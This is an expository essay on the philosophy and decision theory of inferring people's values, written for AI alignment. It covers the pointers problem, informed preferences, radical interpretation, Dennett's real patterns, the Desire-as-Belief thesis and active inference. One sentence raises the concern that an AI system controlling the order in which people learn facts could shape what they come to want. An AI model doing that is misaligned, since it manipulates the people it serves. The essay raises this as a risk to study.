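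Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. Suppose his disgust has two possible causes, an automatic aversion to insects and a real dislike of escamoles. He thinks each is 50% likely, independently of the other, and that either alone would disgust him. Of the four equally likely combinations, three would cause disgust, and two of those three include a real dislike. So when he feels disgusted, he should be 67% sure that he really dislikes escamoles. If he then learns that he has the automatic aversion, the probability falls back to 50%.

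If this account is right, a rater's score is partly a guess about the rater's own values. A developer would need to know how much experience the guess was based on and what the rater believed about the AI system's behaviour.

But people may have no fixed values to discover. Someone who tries escamoles for the first time and dislikes them has arguably learned about escamoles rather than about himself. A teenager who later abandons the cause she lived for may simply have changed. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that people reason as though they had values to discover, and treat whether such values exist as a separate question.

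It is hard to see what could settle which feelings to dismiss. Two people could feel the same disgust at insects, and one could dismiss it as a glitch while the other treats it as part of what he values. Having more feelings would not show which of them was right. Wentworth replies that some quantities are useful even though no amount of data determines them exactly. For example, the temperature of a gas would remain slightly uncertain even if we knew the speed of every particle. But that uncertainty is tiny, while the choice of which feelings to dismiss could decide whether someone values a thing.

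If people who learned the same facts in different orders ended up with the same values, that would be a sign that they had discovered those values. Suppose instead that one twin tastes escamoles before learning that they are ant larvae and loves them for life, while the other learns this before tasting them and never comes to like them. The order would then have helped to create their values. An AI system that controlled what people learned, and when, could influence what they came to want.

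### The ghost's supper

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth discusses values that depend on a mistaken picture of the world. People mostly value things they infer from what they see and hear, such as other people's happiness, and they want these things to be real. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that the friend is happy. But a person's picture of the world may contain things that don't exist. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

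Suppose a woman leaves a meal out every night for her grandmother's ghost and asks an AI system how to make the ghost happier. The system could assure her that the ghost is already happy, but she wants the ghost to be happy, not just to hear that it is. It could ignore her request because there is no ghost, or it could look for something real that might matter to her, such as keeping her grandmother's memory alive, but she didn't ask for that.

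In Lang and Forré's terms, the true strength of "the ghost is happy" is 0 in every trajectory, but the woman perceives it as 1 when the meal is on the table. If she values it at 5, she scores the evening at 5, and a developer with the correct belief model lowers this to 0. The mathematics works and the evening's return is unambiguous, but the result no longer reflects her wish.

Wentworth argues that in such cases, an AI system that uses the person's picture of the world may make bad predictions, but if it uses a better picture, the things the person values may not be in it. He calls this the pointers problem because the person's ideas seem to point to real things, and someone has to work out what, if anything, they point to.

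Many ideas do correspond to something real. Wentworth gives the example of trees, a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and that any careful observer would notice, even one who saw the world very differently from us. A mistaken idea can also be harmless when the person values what it describes only as a means to something else. A patient in 1700 might have wanted his bodily humours balanced to make him healthy. Humours of that kind don't exist, but a modern doctor could still give him the health he wanted. The woman's case is harder if she values the ghost's happiness for its own sake, because the system then has no further goal to serve.

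### Present and informed preferences

An *informed preference* is what someone would want if they knew the relevant facts. The man who walked to café B had an informed preference for café A, and an assistant who knew that A was open should have told him or booked it. Doing so would have corrected his belief about how to get what he wanted without changing how much he valued either meal.

The bettor's case is less clear. If the AI system tells him that his chance of winning is 60%, not 82%, he will cut his stake to 20% of his savings. His average utility tomorrow will rise from −11.2 to 2.0, but the utility he expects today will fall from 22.2 to 2.0. By Brunnermeier and Parker's measure of happiness, which averages the two, he will be worse off. So whether the system has helped him depends on whether his enjoyment of hope counts as one of his values.

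The main argument for using informed preferences is that people generally want their beliefs to be true. De Font-Reaulx's smoker, who would quit if he knew the risks, wouldn't want his doctor to rely on his mistake. Someone who serves only the smoker's present preferences will help him get things he would reject if he understood them.

However, "if they knew the relevant facts" doesn't specify which facts a person learns, in what order or how vividly, and the example of the twins with the escamoles shows why this could matter. An informed version of someone might also want things that the person would now find alien or repellent. Somebody also has to decide what the facts are, and a developer who is wrong about them would override people who are right.

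It seems reasonable to rely on the facts when a belief concerns only how to get something, as at the café. When correcting the belief would remove the desire itself, it is better to tell the person the facts and see how they respond. The woman might stop putting out the meals, or she might say that she has always known there was no ghost and wants to carry on. This approach fails if someone would rather not know, as some people do with genetic tests. The system would then also have to find out the person's preference about how much to be told.

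### Modelling both together

One reply is that an observer can infer beliefs and values together, rather than modelling beliefs first, by using a *joint model* that represents how they affect each other. Inverse planning already allows this, because its prior covers pairs of beliefs and desires.

The observer at the café gave each of her four pairs a prior of 25%. Suppose she now allows for wishful thinking. She still starts out 50% sure that the man prefers A, but she thinks that if he does, there is an 80% chance that he is confident A is open. The priors for the two pairs in which he prefers A become 40% (confident) and 10% (doubtful), and the other two stay at 25%. After he walks to B, she is 84% sure that he prefers B, compared with 72% under the equal priors. His walk is now stronger evidence because a man who preferred A would probably have convinced himself that it was open.

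The 80% was only an assumption, and the observer needs extra data to replace it with an estimate. One approach, suggested by the shock experiments, is to keep the evidence the same and change what is at stake. Suppose the woman with the holiday plan reads one forecast for two towns, and expects sunshine at strength 0.5 in a town she will never visit and 0.7 in the town where she is staying. If the observer already knows that sunshine on holiday is worth 2 to her, then each unit of value adds 0.2 / 2 = 0.1 to the strength she perceives, and this 0.1 is the number to use in the formula.

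The observer could also use evidence so clear that it leaves no room for wishful thinking. If the woman knows it will rain at full strength, her score is the value she places on rain. To study how beliefs change values, the observer would have to ask people what they want before they learn something, soon afterwards, and much later, because a first reaction such as disgust may fade.

Making a model of people more realistic can make their values harder to infer, and joint models make this problem worse. A model in which everyone is rational gives clear but often wrong answers about people's values. For example, it implies that people who drive without a seat belt hardly mind the risk of dying. If the observer allows for laziness, bias and wishful thinking, her model becomes more realistic, but each addition gives her another way to explain the same behaviour, which leaves the person's values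 less certain. At the extreme, a model like Centaur can predict many choices accurately without any separate part that represents values.

A person's values can sometimes be inferred despite this tension. In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, the bettor's beliefs are biased, but his utilities are as definite as a rational person's. In the rain example, wishful thinking added a second possible value, but one question about the woman's expectations ruled it out. The twins are a harder case. If the order in which they learned about escamoles determined whether they came to value them, even a perfectly accurate model could show only what each twin values now, not what they valued before they learned anything.

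## Is there a single correct way to divide a mind into beliefs and values?

The methods so far assume that a person has definite beliefs and values, even if nobody can find out what they are. Two different claims cast doubt on the search for them. The first is that the evidence *underdetermines* the answer. A correct answer exists, but the evidence isn't enough to identify it, just as we can't tell how many people crossed a particular bridge in Rome on a particular day in the year 500. The second is that the answer is *indeterminate*, meaning that there is no single correct answer to find. Similarly, there is no exact point where a mountain ends and the valley begins, so two mapmakers can draw the line in different places without either being wrong.

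### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Philosophers study the stronger claim through *radical interpretation*, a thought experiment in which an interpreter has to work out what a stranger believes, wants and means by his words, without knowing any of the three. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis gives the interpreter every physical fact about the stranger, whom he calls Karl. These facts include everything that happens in Karl's brain, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knew only everything a person would do. If two interpretations still fit Karl equally well, missing evidence can't be the reason.

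Suppose Karl looks out of the window and says "Es regnet". An interpreter could work out what the words mean if she knew what he believed, or what he believes if she knew what the words mean. Donald Davidson, who developed the idea of radical interpretation, concludes in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that she has to settle both together. The same problem applies to Karl's desires, since they also affect what he does. In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, Davidson holds that we can't analyse belief, desire or meaning in terms of the other two.

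Davidson and Lewis both break into the circle with the *principle of charity*, the presumption that the person is mostly reasonable. If it is raining outside Karl's window, the interpreter assumes he believes that it is, so his "Es regnet" probably means that it is raining. Lewis also allows for reasonable mistakes. He looks for one way of learning from evidence that would lead roughly to our beliefs from our evidence and to Karl's beliefs from his. He also looks for one set of basic values that would give roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and Karl's when combined with his.

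Lewis's method resembles the belief models of earlier sections, which also go from evidence to beliefs and then to values. But Lewis adds a *rationalization principle*, which requires that the beliefs and desires of Karl, the person being interpreted, together give him good reasons for what he does. If Karl carries an umbrella under a clear sky, the interpreter may have to revise her view of his beliefs as well as his desires. Lewis criticizes a method based on Davidson's early work for using Karl's non-verbal behaviour to settle his desires but not his beliefs. A developer who fixes her belief model before looking at any scores is open to the same criticism.

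The circle also complicates the advice to ask people what they believe. A rater who says that blunt criticism of a novel is harmless may believe it won't upset the writer, or may not count being upset as harm. Developers and raters usually share a language, so this ambiguity rarely matters for a question like "Is the café open?", but it matters more for words such as "harmful" and "fair".

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, rejects charity. He argues that if interpretation had to be charitable, the philosophical worry that we might be badly wrong about the world could never arise, which he thinks absurd. He would have the interpreter attribute perceptual experiences first, then beliefs and meanings. This order suits a belief model, which starts from what the person observed, but the interpreter would still need a way to infer beliefs from those experiences.

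Charity rules out the reversed account of the woman at the drinks machine, in which she has everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann would call charity a normative assumption. For Lewis, it is part of what "belief" and "desire" mean, because nothing counts as a person's beliefs and desires unless it more or less fits such principles. On his view, the reversed account misuses the words "believe" and "want" rather than describing a possibility the observer has failed to exclude.

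This reply is hard to answer, but the standard of reasonableness is the interpreter's own, as Lewis admits, so charity biases her account of an unusual person towards her own beliefs and values. Lewis asks only for an approximate match with that standard, since Karl, the person being interpreted, may have learned to like raw eel. A developer who interprets millions of people has to decide how approximate the match can be.

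### How much stays open

Davidson thought that the principle of charity leaves some choices of interpretation open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives his example of someone who calls emeralds "blue". The interpreter can decide that the speaker means green by "blue" and has a true belief about emeralds, or that she means blue and has a false one. Davidson held that either choice is acceptable if the interpreter sticks to it, and that nothing makes one of them the right one. He found this no more troubling than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, since having two scales doesn't make temperature any less real.

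The comparison is reassuring for someone who only wants to describe or predict the speaker, but less so for someone who acts on her behalf. The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation also leaves every choice unchanged, but it changes the figure for how bad failing an exam is for the student. An assistant with better information about the exam would need to know which figure to use.

Lewis hoped to avoid the worst kind of indeterminacy, in which two interpretations fit all the principles perfectly but assign different beliefs or desires. He didn't believe this could happen, and if someone proved that it could, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles. He did accept that when no interpretation fits perfectly, several compromises may do equally well, and gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible case.

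Lewis called this a credo, and it is more an expression of confidence than an argument, since he would treat any counterexample as a sign that a principle was missing. It is also little help in practice, because real people are inconsistent and a developer will mostly meet cases like the thief's, where Lewis agrees there may be no single answer.

### Two patterns in one life

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argues that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that others can reliably predict by attributing them. He calls this method the *intentional stance*. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. We can usually predict what an alarm clock will do from knowing what it is designed to do, but we could predict almost nothing about a person without attributing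 beliefs and desires.

Under one of Dennett's rules, we should credit people with the truths that their experience has made available and that bear on their interests. This creates a further problem for settling beliefs before values, because what people believe then depends on what they value. Dennett doesn't normally know the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers in a room, because he doesn't care. Similarly, a rater who cares about security may notice a flaw that another rater misses, even if neither is engaged in motivated reasoning.

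Dennett (1991) explains in *Real Patterns* how beliefs can be real without being objects in the head. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows, where groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, but random noise has changed the colour of some dots. Giving the rule and listing the exceptions takes less space than listing all 900 dots. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the full list. He considers beliefs and desires real because they let us describe a huge number of movements briefly.

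The same data can contain more than one pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Suppose each correctly predicts 90 of her next 100 restaurant orders, but they are wrong about different ones. Each treats his own failures as noise, and neither can improve his account by studying the other's successes. Dennett thinks that both patterns could then be equally real, with no deeper fact about what Ella believes and wants. He rejects Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to temperature scales, because Brown and Jones make different predictions, whereas Celsius and Fahrenheit are two ways of stating the same temperature.

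Dennett claims only that such a tie is possible and gives no example of a real person with two equally good interpretations. A new situation might also break a tie over ordinary dinners, just as the man with the lottery ticket surprised the observer when she offered him the prize itself. Someone could try to break the tie by studying Ella's brain. Dennett accepts that this would improve the predictions, but says it would mean replacing the intentional stance with a far more detailed physical description. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, thought that beliefs are structures in the brain. If so, that detail could show which interpreter was right.

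### Opposite directions of fit

A traditional reason to expect a real division is that beliefs and desires do different jobs. On the view named after David Hume, a belief reflects how a person represents the world, and a desire reflects what they would prefer to be true and moves them to act. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2008) describes this view before challenging Lewis's defence of it.

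Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call *direction of fit*. In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match what is written, the shopper should change the basket, whereas the detective should change his notes. Beliefs are like the detective's notes, and desires are like the shopping list.

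Some philosophers think that a single state can be both a belief and a desire, and call it a *besire*. When a kind man sees that his friend is upset, that may be enough to move him to comfort her. Humeans reply that if he were depressed, he might see her distress just as clearly and feel no urge to help, so the belief and the desire must be separate states that usually occur together. Defenders of besires can answer that a depressed man doesn't see her distress in the same way. It is hard to think of an experiment that would settle this. Simpler animals may offer clearer cases, since a honeybee's dance both indicates where food is and sends other bees there.

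If some mental states are both beliefs and desires ("besires"), a belief model can't properly represent them. For example, if seeing a reply as cruel partly consists in disapproving of it, a developer can't correct a rater's perception of the reply without also changing the rater's values.

### Desire as belief

A more ambitious alternative to Hume's view is that a rational person desires something exactly as much as they believe it to be good. If this were true, a complete belief model would already contain the person's values. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, describe how Lewis formulated this idea as the "Desire-as-Belief Thesis" in papers of 1988 and 1996, and then used decision theory to refute it. In the simplest version, things are either good (1) or not good (0), so that for any proposition A

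$$\text{des}(A) = \text{prob}(A \text{ is good})$$

Here is a simplified form of the argument. A woman has applied for a job. Getting it would be worth 1 to her if it is a good job for her and 0 if it isn't, and she assigns these probabilities:

| | The job is good for her | The job is not good for her |
|---|---|---|
| She gets it | 30% | 20% |
| She doesn't get it | 30% | 20% |

She is 60% sure that the job is good. In Jeffrey's decision theory, the desirability of getting it is the average desirability of the ways she could get it, which is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. So far, the two sides of the equation are equal.

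A friend on the hiring panel then tells her that she won't miss out on a job that would have been wrong for her. This rules out the bottom right-hand cell, so the other three have to be rescaled to add up to 100%. Her probability that the job is good rises to 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. But the friend hasn't ruled out any of the ways she could get the job, and their relative probabilities haven't changed, so the desirability of getting it is still 0.6, while the thesis requires it to be 0.75.

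The numbers don't matter. Let E be the proposition that A is true or A is good, or both. Learning E rules out no way for A to be true, so the desirability of A stays the same. But E is certain to be true if A is good, so

$$\text{prob}(A \text{ is good} \mid E) = \frac{\text{prob}(A \text{ is good})}{\text{prob}(E)}$$

This is higher than before unless the person was already certain of E or certain that A is not good. The thesis therefore can't hold both before and after an ordinary piece of learning.

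In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) replies that people should desire things according to their *expected* goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. For the woman, this is the average goodness of the cases in which she gets the job, and it is 0.6 both before and after the tip. Broome thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept this view. It keeps a close link between desire and belief, but leaves open whether the goodness is a fact she has beliefs about or a reflection of what she already wants.

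Some philosophers have instead disputed the argument itself. Hájek and Pettit point out that if what is good depends partly on a person's state of mind, "the job is good" may express a different proposition after the tip. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that Lewis relied on an assumption that conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory he was using. Even without that assumption, they refute every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness. The simple equation therefore looks untenable, unless "good" changes meaning in the way Hájek and Pettit describe. But its failure doesn't show that beliefs and desires are separate things in the brain.

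### Preferences as predictions

*Active inference*, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, seems to do without desires altogether. It represents preferences as prior expectations, so that someone who wants to be warm "expects" to be warm, and acts to make the expectation come true. When the person compares plans, one quantity to keep low is the *risk* of each plan π, which measures how far its predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones:

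$$\text{risk}(\pi) = \sum_{o} q(o \mid \pi)\,\log\frac{q(o \mid \pi)}{p(o)}$$

Here q gives the probability of each outcome o if the person follows the plan, and p gives the prior expectations that stand for preferences. The full theory adds a penalty for plans that would leave the person unsure of their situation, but this penalty makes no difference in a simple case like lunch.

We can translate the man's values of 10, 6 and 0 for café A, café B and a wasted walk by making p proportional to the exponential of each value. He then "expects" to eat at A with probability 98.2%, at B with probability 1.8%, and hardly ever to waste a walk. The risk is 4.33 for walking to A, which he thinks is 50% likely to be open, and 4.02 for walking to B, so he goes to B, as before. The translation isn't exact, because the formula favours plans with uncertain results. If B were worth 5.5 to him, he would go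 to A, although B would have the higher expected value.

The man now has two probabilities for getting a meal at A. He predicts a 50% chance of getting one if he goes there, while his preference is an "expectation" of 98.2%. If he finds A shut ten days in a row, the prediction should fall but the preference should stay the same. Otherwise, he would lose his taste for A's food merely because he couldn't get it. An expectation that he acts to fulfil, and doesn't revise in response to evidence, has the direction of fit of a desire.

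Replies to the *dark room problem*, the objection that a creature that only avoided surprises would sit in a dark room until it starved, also recast desires as expectations. Defenders of active inference usually answer that the creature has persistent expectations of being fed and of exploring. These expectations function as desires, so for choices between plans, active inference mostly relabels the distinction between beliefs and desires. Its account of movement comes closer to removing the distinction. In that account, the brain raises an arm by predicting how a raised arm would feel, and reflexes make the prediction true, so one signal is both a prediction and a command.

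### What brains keep apart

Realists reply that the brain itself may contain one system that learns what the world is like and another that determines what matters. In an experiment published in 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of disgustingly salty water. The rats began to turn away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make them short of salt, a state they had never been in before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt again. They had learned nothing new about the lever, but its value to them changed at once, which is hard to explain if the brain stores what the lever predicts and how much it matters together.

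Habits are evidence against a single correct division. In experiments in the early 1980s, the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with illness. Rats with little training pressed less afterwards, but rats with a lot of training kept pressing. A common explanation is that a habit stores only how rewarding an action has been. It is like remembering that walking to café A is worth 5, but not that the 5 came from a 50% chance of a meal worth 10. Nobody could recover the belief and the value from the 5, even by looking inside the brain. Researchers have had trouble showing that long training has the same effect in people.

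Brain scans of people also show mixing. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues reported in 2011 that signals in one region, the ventral striatum, reflected both habit-like learning and calculation from a model of the task. A scan averages over many cells, so separate systems might still exist side by side. The division may therefore be real for some choices and missing for others. A rat's need for salt is also very different from a person's views about honesty, which may have no bodily signal of their own.

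### Acting when several divisions fit

If the evidence merely underdetermines Ella's values, an assistant that picks the wrong account has made a mistake, and more evidence might prevent it. If Brown's and Jones's accounts are equally correct, no further evidence about what she wants now would help, but the assistant still has to order her dinner. Suppose their accounts give these values:

| Dish | Brown's account | Jones's account |
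|---|---|---|
| Steak | 10 | 4 |
| Lobster | 6 | 9 |
| Pasta | 5 | 5 |

Lewis (1983) suggests in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that when the best interpretations of a person tie, we can credit the person with only the attitudes on which those interpretations agree. Both accounts of Ella put lobster above pasta, so the assistant shouldn't order pasta if lobster is available. They disagree about steak and lobster, so on this approach Ella has no definite preference between those two. Lewis also mentions the more daring option of crediting the person with every attitude in any of the tied interpretations. Ella would then prefer steak to lobster and lobster to steak, so the assistant couldn't tell which to order.

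Averaging the two accounts' scores would give a complete ranking, but that ranking would depend on the unit of each scale, which is arbitrary. Lobster averages 7.5 and steak 7, so lobster ranks first. If we double all of Brown's numbers, his account of Ella stays the same, but steak ranks first, by 12 to 10.5. The assistant would need a reason to treat one unit on Brown's scale as equal to one on Jones's. Acting only on agreement avoids this problem, because changing the units never changes which dish ranks higher in either account.

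However, agreement is useful only if the assistant is strict about which accounts it considers. If it admitted both Brown's account and the reversed version, the two would disagree about every pair of dishes, leaving the assistant with no agreement to act on. It first needs some principle like charity to exclude the absurd accounts.

The assistant could also ask Ella. If she has no definite preference between steak and lobster, her answer may create one. Dennett describes how people ordering a meal often have to say something more specific than what they wanted, and then acquire an interest in getting exactly what they said. Once Ella has said "lobster", the assistant has a good reason to order it. But if she might as easily have said "steak" had the question been worded differently, the assistant has helped decide what she wants.
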